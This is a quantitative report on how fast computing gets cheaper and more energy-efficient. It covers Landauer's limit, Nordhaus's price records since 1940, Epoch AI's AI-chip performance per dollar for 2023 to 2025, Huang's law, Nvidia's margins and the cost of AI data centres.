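Designing hardware and software together can also give large gains. In The Next Platform's *The Supercomputing Efficiency Curve Bends In The Right Direction*, Koomey described research in which this approach made systems 5 to 7.6 times as efficient as a conventional design. That equals about three years of growth at 80 percent a year, and a team cannot repeat the gain on a system it has already optimised.

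### Can efficiency offset the growth of AI?

*Today's AI business models are so 19th century* (Heck, 2026), published in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, makes the optimistic case that AI has no energy problem. Heck reads Koomey's law to mean that the energy needed for computing falls by at least half every two years, so AI can keep growing exponentially without using more energy. If a company launched a model in 2031 instead of 2029 as planned, better chips would offset the doubling in energy use.

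The rate is about right for the leading AI chips, though "at least" is too strong, since most of the full-load records above are slower. But efficiency that doubles every two years holds electricity use steady only if computing also doubles every two years. ITPro cites an Epoch AI estimate that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. Dividing by an annual efficiency gain of 1.4-fold leaves the power needed by each year's new chips growing about 1.8-fold. Chip designers would need 2.6 years to offset one year's growth in computing, so a single two-year delay would not be enough, and the delays would have to keep lengthening. Heck also proposes capping the energy each AI company may use. His argument makes sense as a case for slowing AI to match gains in chip efficiency, but it doesn't describe what AI companies are doing.

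Electricity also matters for the 80 percent assumption, although it is now a small part of the total cost. Ho and colleagues put an H100's price at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, with power at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Suppose computing per dollar of total cost rose 80 percent a year while energy efficiency rose 40 percent a year and electricity prices stayed flat. Electricity would take up a growing share of the cost, reaching all of it after nine and a half years. If energy efficiency rose at Koomey's 31 percent a year, that would take seven and a half years. Computing per dollar can therefore grow faster than energy efficiency for several years, but at these rates it could not keep growing 80 percent a year for twenty years.

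### How many doublings remain

Physics sets a minimum for the energy of ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

An H100 uses 700 watts to do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so each operation uses 7 × 10^-13 joules, or 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. A multiplication takes in two 16-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 16 bits. At 16 bits per operation, efficiency could improve 15-million-fold, or 24 doublings, before reaching the limit. Real circuits also erase bits at every intermediate step. If a 16-bit multiplier has 4,800 transistors, as Ho and colleagues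 roughly estimate, and a tenth of them switch each time, the possible improvement falls to about 500,000-fold, or 19 doublings. Those 19 to 24 doublings would take 38 to 48 years at one doubling every two years, or 22 to 28 years at 80 percent a year.

Earlier estimates are similar. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that computers could become 10^11 times as efficient. Koomey and colleagues estimated that the industry had achieved a 40,000-fold improvement between 1985 and 2009, which left about 21 doublings. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) projected that the historical trend would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years. The 15-year figure assumes that every transistor in an Intel server chip discards a bit.

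Engineers will hit practical limits well before that. At Landauer's minimum, random heat would flip bits constantly, and Ho and colleagues expect reliable storage to need 10 to 100 times as much energy. Wires are a bigger obstacle. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length, and the capacitance of a centimetre of on-chip wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) for a 16-bit operation, 600 for sending one bit across a chip and around 5,000 for reading one bit from main memory. Most of that energy would still be needed even if the arithmetic used none.

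To combine these limits, Ho and colleagues set a range for each quantity, such as voltage, wire length and the number of transistors that switch per operation, and drew random values from the ranges many times. Their central estimate is that the best possible chip of the present kind would be about 200 times as efficient as an H100, which is 7.7 doublings. That would take about 15 years at one doubling every two years, or about nine at 80 percent a year. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, or between 5 and 10 doublings.

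*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues for brain-inspired hardware, is more pessimistic. It puts the minimum for present technology at about 100 femtojoules per operation, less than three doublings of efficiency beyond an H100. But Ho and colleagues list a similar figure for the arithmetic alone on existing chips, and their central estimate implies a minimum of 3 or 4 femtojoules. The 100-femtojoule figure is better read as a limit on current designs.

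The 200-fold estimate leaves out other kinds of machine, including analog chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits and so escape Landauer's limit. A US Department of Energy roadmap, cited in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), aims to make microelectronics 100 times as efficient in ten years and 1,000 times as efficient in twenty. Those targets require gains of 58 percent a year in the first decade, a doubling every 1.5 years, and 26 percent a year in the second, a doubling every three years.

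## The price of a computation on whole computers since 1940

The longest record of the full cost of computing, not just its electricity, comes from the economist William Nordhaus. Koomey and colleagues used his speed ratings. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), covers 187.

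### Putting clerks and computers on one scale

The unit on Nordhaus's scale is one person working by hand. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has a computing power of one. To rate early machines on the same scale, Nordhaus used a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who defined computing power as the information a machine produces each second:

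power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × add time + multiply time) / 8)

Memory and word length are in bits, and times are in seconds. The numerator increases with word length and memory. The denominator is the average time per operation in a job with seven additions for every multiplication. A five-digit number takes 16.6 bits, and Nordhaus gave the clerk a memory of one digit, or 3.3 bits. The numerator is then 16.0 and the denominator 16.1 seconds, so the clerk's power is almost exactly one.

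Nordhaus had to measure performance differently in different eras. For machines built until about 1944, he relied mainly on addition speed, because almost all commercial machines only added. For computers built from then until about 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation that also counts the time spent reading and writing data. For later machines he used standard test programs, including the SPEC suite, whose tasks range from playing chess to simulating a car crash.

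Joining different tests into one scale can introduce errors that build up over time. As a check, a Dell computer was timed on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. Its power was 470 billion times a person's by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times on the joined scale. That gap is small for a scale linking so many tests, although the check covers only arithmetic.

Nordhaus calculated each machine's cost by charging 10 percent of its price a year for interest and 10 percent for depreciation, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, adding operating costs and removing general inflation. On those assumptions, a $2,000 computer costs 20 cents an hour before operating costs. In the 2002 data, operating costs made up about 4 percent of the cost of computing on ENIAC and 42 percent on a Dell workstation from 2000. Nordhaus's measure is therefore much closer to total cost than a chip's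 speed divided by its price is, though it leaves out software and networking.

### Growth by decade

Progress before the Second World War was slow. Mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Nordhaus found that the trend broke sharply, most likely in 1944, although the break may have come a year earlier or later.

The 2007 paper reports logarithmic growth rates, in which a doubling every year counts as 69 percent. Its average of 45 percent a year since 1945 is therefore 57 percent in ordinary terms. The table shows both versions of Nordhaus's estimates as ordinary growth in computing per dollar.

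| 2002 version | Growth per year | Doubling time | 2007 version | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–50 | 67% | 1.4 years | 1945–55 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1950–60 | 59% | 1.5 years | 1955–65 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1960–70 | 30% | 2.6 years | 1965–75 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1970–80 | 29% | 2.7 years | 1975–85 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1980–90 | 70% | 1.3 years | 1985–95 | 110% | 0.9 years |
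| 1990–2001 | 80% | 1.2 years | 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

Roodman uses a similar long-run rate in Epoch AI's comparison of technologies. Computing per dollar grew by about 51 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every 1.7 years. The 2002 version of Nordhaus's estimates covers the same years, so the two rates may share the same data and should not count as independent evidence. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, conclude that the price of AI is falling six times as fast as the price of compute did. But the compute series stops in 2001, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out, so it leaves out the slower years that followed.

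Growth of 51 percent a year for 61 years multiplies the computing a dollar buys by about 80 billion. At 80 percent a year, the multiple would have been 45,000 times larger.

### Two decades above 80 percent

In the 2007 version, the fastest decade was 1985 to 1995, when cost-efficiency rose 110 percent a year. From 1985 to 2006 it rose 96 percent a year on average, doubling about once a year. In the 2002 version, the fastest stretch was 1990 to 2001, at 80 percent a year. Complete computers averaged gains of at least 80 percent a year for about a decade in both versions, and for about two decades in the 2007 version.

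Microprocessors, not vacuum tubes, drove these gains. In the 2002 data, a typical electronic machine of around 1950 had about 4,700 times the computing power of a late mechanical calculator but cost about 340 times as much, some $2 million in 1996 dollars. Nordhaus's 2007 paper lists 1945 to 1955 in its conclusion as one of the two fastest periods, but its own regression shows much faster gains from 1995 to 2006.

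With microprocessors, computers became faster and cheaper at the same time. Between 1980 and 1990, the price of a typical machine fell from about $41,000 to $5,800 in 1996 dollars, while its computing power rose 20-fold. By 2000 the price was down to $2,100 and computing power had risen another 156-fold. Clock speeds rose about 36-fold in the 1990s, so everything else contributed a further factor of about four. Clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, which ended this main source of growth.

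Some of the gain in the 1980s came from buyers switching from mainframes to personal computers, which they could do only once. Because of this shift in Nordhaus's sample, the median computer of the 1980s had only twice the power of the 1970s median, and half the memory. The fast decade also followed the slowest one, so cost-efficiency grew by an average of 62 percent a year from 1975 to 1995, doubling every 1.4 years. Nordhaus could not explain the earlier slowdown.

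### How much depends on the test and the price

Gains in the fast years look smaller when measured with everyday software. For 1992 to 2002, Nordhaus compared his own scale with WorldBench, *PC World* magazine's set of tests on common programs. Performance per dollar grew 86 percent a year on his scale (doubling every 1.1 years) and 68 percent on WorldBench (every 1.3 years). Tests of ordinary software also differed from each other. Over eleven months in 1998 and 1999, measured improvement across the same 30 computers was 27 percent a year on WorldBench and 46 percent on a rival test, SYSmark98. Nordhaus asked the publishers why and got no explanation.

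Changes in the tasks computers perform can also hide progress. A computer of 2000 could browse the web or edit photographs, which no machine of 1950 could do at any price. Nordhaus concluded that the true cost of computing had, if anything, fallen faster than his figures show.

Government statisticians adjust for quality differently, by estimating what buyers pay for features such as memory and disk size and then working out how much the price of a computer with fixed features has changed. For personal computers between 1993 and 2004, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics index implies that a dollar bought 37 percent more each year, a doubling every 2.2 years. Nordhaus's measure gives 78 percent a year for 1990 to 2002, a doubling every 1.2 years.

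Part of that gap arises because a computer includes more than its processor. In late 2005, a Dell desktop sold for $809, of which $218 was for the processor. The rest paid for things like disk drives, ports, assembly and pre-loaded software, whose prices fell more slowly. But Nordhaus calculated that removing these extras would raise the 40-year growth rate only from about 57 to 62 percent, so they cannot explain most of the difference. The official indexes also measured components rather than performance.

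List prices can distort the rate too, but only if discounts change. Suppose buyers paid 10 percent below list price at the start of a decade and 40 percent below it at the end. The computing they got for each dollar would have grown about 4 percent a year faster than the rate calculated from list prices.

### Slower growth after 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett Institute, extend the record to 2022. They measure processors, not complete computers, and match SPEC scores to prices from three websites, averaging the prices where the sites disagree. One site appears to collect its prices from Amazon and eBay, and volunteers supply the other two. Most of the scores come from high-end servers, so the sample may not represent the computers that most people buy.

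Their paper labels its rates as percentages, but they are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100. An entry of 19.5 therefore means growth of 57 percent a year. The table gives ordinary percentage growth in performance per dollar for each of the four SPEC tests.

| SPEC test | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, many tasks at once | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Whole numbers, one task | 29% | 15% | 6% |
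| Floating point, many tasks at once | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Floating point, one task | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Average | 57% | 23% | 3% |
| Doubling time of the average | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |

Between 2000 and 2005, processors sustained cost-efficiency gains of 80 percent a year on tests that let them run many tasks at once, but made far smaller gains on a single task. After 2005, they came close to that rate on none of the tests. Coyle and Hampton's estimates show a statistically significant slowdown after 2005 on three of the four tests, although their summary says the fall in costs slowed only from the mid-2010s. They suggest that demand from AI and pandemic chip shortages may help explain why single-task floating-point computing became more expensive after 2015.

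The last column excludes GPUs. When Coyle and Hampton add them, growth from 2015 to 2022 rises from 3 percent a year to between 4 and 21 percent (doubling times of 16 and 3.6 years), depending on whether they assume that GPUs made up 5 or 50 percent of computing by the end of the period. They also tracked what Amazon charged British customers to rent computers, a price that has to cover buildings, power and staff as well as chips. Adjusted for inflation and performance, this price fell fastest around late 2013, when competitors entered the market, and more slowly afterwards.

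Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, had already found a slowdown with different data. Over the previous couple of decades, computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years, a gain of 78 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.2 years. In the newer data, the same gain appeared to take about twelve years, which is 21 percent a year, or a doubling every 3.6 years. Grace used the theoretical speeds of GPUs and a collection of benchmark results for real machines. The sources conflicted so often that Grace called the finding tentative.

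In 2002 Nordhaus extended the rate of the 1990s and projected that a machine with the computing capacity of a human brain would cost about $2,000 by 2025 and $1 by 2035. Assuming gains of 80 percent a year leads to this kind of forecast. At that rate, a dollar would have bought about 400,000 times as much computing in 2022 as in 2000, but it bought about 90 times as much on the average of Coyle and Hampton's four tests.

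The size of the slowdown is less certain than the long-run average because measurement errors distort a growth rate more over a short period. If a measurement at one end of a 60-year record is wrong by up to a factor of three, a true rate of 50 percent a year could appear as 47 to 53 percent. Over ten years, the same error could make it appear as 34 to 67 percent. The rate of about 50 percent a year is therefore well established for complete computers between 1940 and the early 2000s, but the later figures cover shorter periods and are mostly for processors alone.

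## Performance per dollar of AI chips

AI developers do most of their computing on GPUs and similar chips, which Coyle and Hampton's processor prices mostly leave out. An August 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, the source of the 49 percent yearly gain quoted earlier, covers 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, quarter by quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025.

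### What buyers got for their money, 2023 to 2025

For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the speed of all the chips sold and divides it by all the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Speed is measured in bit-operations per second, which adjusts for how many bits long the numbers are. The average is weighted by spending, so a chip that few people buy hardly affects it, however good it is. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e had 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but it accounted for less than 3 percent of spending, compared with 53 percent for the GB300.

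In constant 2025 dollars, the average rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar to 1.4 × 10^12. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters grows 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent (doubling times of 2.3 and 1.4 years) excludes 80 percent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November, still gives 49 percent.

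Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. The table gives averages calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures, where 1 is the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Share of spending on Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
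| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Spring 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Late 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Spring 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Summer 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Late 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

By spring 2024, the H100 and its close relative the H200 accounted for 70 percent of spending. While most buyers were choosing the same chip, average performance per dollar could improve only if that chip got cheaper, and its price fell slowly. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, its performance per dollar rose 25 percent over the three years. Blackwell then offered 1.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, and buyers switched to it within about a year.

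Chips bought in 2025 delivered on average 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. The previous year's gain was only 23 percent, so one year is not enough to conclude that the industry has beaten 80 percent a year. Over ten years, the 2025 rate would multiply performance per dollar about 650-fold, the 2024 rate 8-fold and the fitted trend 54-fold.

Any product that improves in generations will have some years of gains above its long-run trend. Suppose, for illustration, that a new chip with 2.2 times the performance per dollar comes out every two years and that all buyers switch to it during its first year. Average performance per dollar then rises 120 percent in one year and not at all in the next, which works out to a trend of 48 percent a year.

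Trade policy also raised the 2025 figure. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet American export rules, has about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It made up about 10 percent of spending in 2024 and almost none by late 2025. Without the H20, the gain in 2025 would have been about 83 percent instead of 91.

The twelve quarters of data contain only one complete change of chip generation, which is too few to average out these jumps, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval. Comparing the first quarter with the last, instead of fitting a curve, gives 40 percent a year. In the last quarter of 2025, when most buyers were already on Blackwell, the average rose only about 2 percent.

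Another jump may have started since. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, ending in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If Rubin becomes the main purchase 18 months after the GB300 did, it would need 1.8 times the GB300's performance per dollar to keep up a trend of 49 percent a year, and 2.4 times to keep up 80 percent.

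### A nine-year check

The 37-fold gain over the longer period from Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to the GB300 also works out to 49 percent a year.

The agreement is limited evidence, because both results depend on Epoch AI's score for the GB300, which is about 200 times the P100's. In Epoch AI's table of chip speeds, GPUs of the GB300's generation are only about 130 times as fast as the P100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The most likely cause of the difference is 4-bit arithmetic. On most chips, halving the length of the numbers doubles the operations per second, so the count of bit-operations stays the same. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the B300, a GPU of the same generation, instead does 3.1 times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones. That would raise its score by a factor of 1.55, from about 130 times the P100's to about 200 times.

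Measured by 16-bit speed, the gain since the P100 falls from 37-fold to 24-fold, or 42 percent a year. Discounting the GB300 in the same way lowers annual growth since 2023 from 49 to about 40 percent, and the 2025 gain from 91 to about 66 percent. Buyers who can run their models in 4-bit numbers get the extra speed, so 49 percent is a fair figure for them. For a forecast, 40 percent is a safer starting point, because chipmakers cannot keep moving to shorter number formats.

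### GPU records back to 2006

Older studies cover more generations of chips. In 2022, Epoch AI divided the 32-bit speed of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 by their prices. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33 percent a year. For the 26 models that researchers had used to train notable AI systems, it doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 40 percent a year, though with so few chips the confidence interval runs from 25 to 57 percent. Epoch AI suspected that researchers had moved to better GPUs over time, which would make the hardware seem to improve faster than it did. It considered a doubling time of about 2.5 years the best estimate and anything below 2 years implausible.

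Its own later figure of 1.7 years falls in that implausible range, but the two studies measure different things. The older one gives every GPU model equal weight, including gaming cards, and counts only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The newer one counts the chips AI companies buy and their special circuits for AI work.

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. They found prices for 68 of the 102 chips, and 16-bit speed per dollar among those 68 grew 41 percent a year. Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for these products, and large customers negotiate their own.

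| Record | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used for AI research, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit with sparsity | 2007–2025 | 50% | 1.7 years |
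| Epoch AI, AI chips weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

Recent Nvidia GPUs support sparsity, which means they can skip multiplications by zero. This doubles their peak speed, but only when at least two of every four numbers are zero, so the 50 percent rate applies only to models that engineers have prepared for it.

The studies disagree more about speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit speed grew 62 percent a year, while Epoch AI estimates 36 percent. Most of the gap comes from how they treat tensor cores, the circuits for matrix arithmetic that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The first chip to have them, the V100, did 31 trillion 16-bit operations a second on its ordinary cores and about 120 trillion on its tensor cores. Epoch AI tracks the two kinds of core separately, so its trend excludes this fourfold jump. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat them as one series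 because both kinds compete for space on the same chip. Their estimate better describes what buyers received, but Epoch AI's is a better guide to the gains that could be repeated, because a company can add tensor cores to a chip that lacks them only once.

Rising prices offset much of the gain in speed. For the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, 16-bit speed grew 69 percent a year and the launch price grew 22.7 percent, which doubles it every 3.4 years. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 37 percent a year (1.687 / 1.227). Power ratings rose only 8.6 percent a year, so speed per watt grew faster, at 55 percent a year, doubling every 1.6 years.

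| Measure, fastest Nvidia GPU of each year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 69% | 1.3 years |
| 64-bit speed | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 30% | 2.7 years |
| Launch price | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Rated power | 9% | 8.4 years |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 55% | 1.6 years |
| 16-bit speed per unit of memory bandwidth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 6% | 13 years |

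The last row matters for any job that has to wait for data. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, and a dollar buys hardly more of it each year. Suppose a job spends 50 seconds on arithmetic and then 50 seconds moving data. Across all 102 GPUs, 16-bit speed grew 62 percent a year and bandwidth 23 percent. After five years at those rates, the arithmetic takes 4.4 seconds and moving the data takes 18. The job runs 4.5 times as fast, a gain of 35 percent a year. Launch prices across all the GPUs rose 15 percent a year, so the work done per dollar grows by only 17 percent a year.

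### Huang's law

One hardware trend, Huang's law, is faster than 80 percent a year. According to Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's own blog, *IEEE Spectrum* was the first to name the trend after Huang, and a *Wall Street Journal* column popularized the name.

Huang's law has no fixed rate. Huang originally spoke of a 25-fold improvement every five years, which gives the 90 percent a year mentioned earlier. The newspaper column, quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, said that performance more than doubles every two years, which is more than 41 percent a year. By 2023 Nvidia was describing a 1,000-fold gain in ten years, or 100 percent a year. At a trade show in 2024, Huang presented a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, which Del Sozzo and colleagues convert to 138 percent a year, a doubling every 0.8 years. None of these rates accounts for price.

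Slides by Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, show that the ten-year version compares the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations a second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. The K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers, but the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers with sparsity. Without sparsity, the H100 does 2,000 trillion. Merritt reports Dally's breakdown of the gain by cause.

| Cause | Factor over ten years | Growth per year |
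|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 29% |
| Smaller, faster transistors | 2.5 | 10% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 7% |
| All four together | 1,000 | 100% |

Cutting the length of the numbers to a quarter produced a 16-fold gain, because the circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks roughly with the square of their length. Without shorter formats, the 1,000-fold gain would have been 62-fold, or 51 percent a year. Without shorter formats or sparsity, it would have been 31-fold, or 41 percent a year.

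The eight-year version of Huang's law compares the P100, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with the B200, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two, which leaves a 130-fold gain in speed, or 84 percent a year. If the price rose 22.7 percent a year, as it did for Nvidia's fastest GPUs in general, speed per dollar rose about 50 percent a year. Huang's law therefore agrees with the other records when adjusted for price and number format.

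A hypothetical example shows how changing number formats inflates a trend. A company's chips get 40 percent faster every year in 16-bit arithmetic, at a constant price. Each halving of the number length doubles the operations per second. The company advertises 16-bit speed at first, 8-bit speed from the second year, and 4-bit speed from the fourth year on.

| Years since the start | Advertised format | Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | Advertised speed | Apparent growth per year |
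|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16-bit | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 8-bit | 2.0 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 4 | 4-bit | 3.8 | 15 | 98% |
| 8 | 4-bit | 15 | 59 | 66% |
| 20 | 4-bit | 840 | 3,300 | 50% |

The advertised speed nearly doubles each year for four years. A forecaster who extended that rate to the twentieth year would expect about 860,000 times the original speed instead of 3,300. To maintain that rate, the company would have to use 2-bit numbers in the sixth year, 1-bit numbers in the eighth and half a bit in the tenth.

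Loss of accuracy is likely to end the move to shorter number formats sooner. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, a 4-bit number 16 and a 2-bit number four. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that engineers need special methods to fit a model into short numbers, and that these methods add work and don't suit every kind of data. They call it implausible that formats can keep shrinking.

According to Merritt, Dally was more hopeful in 2023 and expected Huang's law to continue, with further gains from simpler numbers, more sparsity, and better circuits for memory and communication. But a factor of 200 in the 1,000-fold gain had come from shorter numbers and complex instructions, which Dally later described as largely exhausted.

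### Production cost and price

Nvidia charges several times what its chips cost to make, so a lower markup could give buyers more computing per dollar even without technical progress.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of one Blackwell GPU. Memory costs about $2,900. Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory into one unit, costs $1,100, and units that fail during packaging add roughly $1,000 because Nvidia cannot recover the parts inside them. The two pieces of silicon that do the computing cost only about $900, even though Epoch AI assumes that around 40 percent of such pieces are defective. The remaining $500 or so covers power components, the circuit board and assembly. The estimate excludes research, software and networking.

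Nvidia reportedly sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) of about 80 percent. The investment firm Raymond James estimates that the older H100 cost $3,320 to produce, according to TechRadar. The table uses these figures, along with Epoch AI's 2024 price for the H100 and the midpoint of the price range for the B200.

| | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
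|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 990 | 2,200 | 2.2 |
| Price | $28,000 | $35,000 | 1.25 |
| Production cost | $3,320 | $6,400 | 1.9 |
| Price divided by production cost | 8.4 | 5.5 | 0.65 |
| Speed per dollar of price | 35 billion | 63 billion | 1.8 |
| Speed per dollar of production cost | 300 billion | 340 billion | 1.15 |

On these rough figures, the buyer's performance per dollar rose 1.8-fold from one chip to the next, but performance per dollar of production cost rose only 15 percent. The rest came from a lower markup. Even at $40,000, the B200 would sell for a smaller multiple of its production cost than the H100 did. The comparison is a little unfair to the B200 because peak speed does not reflect its 2.4 times larger memory. Even so, a good part of the jump in 2025 seems to have come from Nvidia's pricing rather than cheaper manufacturing.

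Nvidia's markup can fall further, but not indefinitely. If the gross margin falls from m to n while production cost stays the same, performance per dollar rises by a factor of (1 − n)/(1 − m), so a fall from 75 percent to 50 percent would double it. Nvidia's prices also have to cover the cost of its engineers and other staff. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion, which leaves $38.3 billion for production and operating costs. If it had sold the same products at a price that just covered those costs, its customers would have received about three times as much performance per dollar.

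A threefold gain equals less than two years of growth at 80 percent a year. Spread over ten years, it would add about 12 percent a year, raising a 49 percent trend to 66 percent and a 40 percent trend to 56 percent.

Google's TPUs appear to give more performance per dollar than Nvidia's H100 because their cost figure leaves out the designer's profit. Google designs the TPUs and, for most of the period, kept them for its own use and its cloud customers, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners instead of a selling price. On that basis, the TPU v6e gives 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, almost six times as much as an H100 at its selling price. But Nvidia's B200 gives about 5.5 × 10^12 per dollar of production cost, about 50 percent more than the TPU, so the figures don't show that Google has a cheaper way to compute. Outside customers don't get the TPU's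 whole advantage, because Google adds its own margin when it rents the chips out.

A shift of spending towards chips like the TPU v6e would still raise the average. If the TPU v6e, priced at what it costs Google, had taken half of all spending at the end of 2025, the average would have been about 1.7 times as high, a gain equal to roughly one year of growth at 80 percent.

Competition has not yet forced down Nvidia's margin, which was 73.4 percent in the autumn quarter of 2025 and 74.8 percent a year later. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects 71 to 72 percent in the following quarter, and quotes the investor Lior Prosor, who thinks the company may lose part of the market for inference chips. But customers are still paying more to rent its older GPUs, so Nvidia has little reason to cut prices. According to a Russian news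 report, *Хуанг ушел, а рекордная выручка осталась* (2026), Nvidia attributes the expected dip to more expensive components and to contracts it had already signed at fixed prices. A margin that falls for those reasons does not give buyers more computing per dollar.

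## The cost of compute from whole AI data centres

GPUs account for only about two-fifths of the cost of building an AI data centre, so a forecast of cost-efficiency also has to allow for the other costs. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimates the cost of one gigawatt of capacity, enough for about 430,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, at around $35 billion.

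| Item | Share of building cost |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% |
| Mechanical and electrical systems | almost a third |
| Networking | 13% |
| Ordinary processors (CPUs) | 3% |
| Storage | 1–1.5% |
| Everything else | about a tenth |

The electrical systems include generators (6 percent of the total), transformers (5 percent) and back-up power supplies (4 percent). Cooling equipment accounts for about 4 percent. Memory is not listed separately because the price of the GPU includes most of its cost. Nvidia's gross profit is about 29 percent of the total, or $10 billion per gigawatt.

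Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computer hardware. Nvidia has cited $50–60 billion, which Bernstein thinks refers to later, more expensive generations.

### From building cost to yearly cost

Computer hardware makes up a larger share of the yearly cost than of the upfront cost, because owners replace it sooner than the buildings. Epoch AI converts each purchase into a yearly charge that repays the money with interest over the asset's life. The charge is 24 percent of the price for servers and networking and 13 percent for buildings. These rates give $7.2 billion a year for hardware and $1.8 billion for everything else at the $44 billion site.

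Electricity adds about $0.6 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71 percent and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.14, meaning that the site draws 1.14 watts for every watt that reaches the computers. Bernstein assumes full load and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives $1.3 billion.

On these numbers the site costs $9.6 billion a year. Hardware makes up 75 percent of that, buildings and their equipment 19 percent and electricity 6 percent. Epoch AI's own model, which uses somewhat different inputs and also includes staff, maintenance, water and taxes, gives $8.5 billion.

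The annual cost depends heavily on how long owners keep the hardware. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if they replace it after three years, and falls to $7 billion if they keep it for seven. Fast progress in chips therefore adds to annual costs when it leads owners to scrap working machines early.

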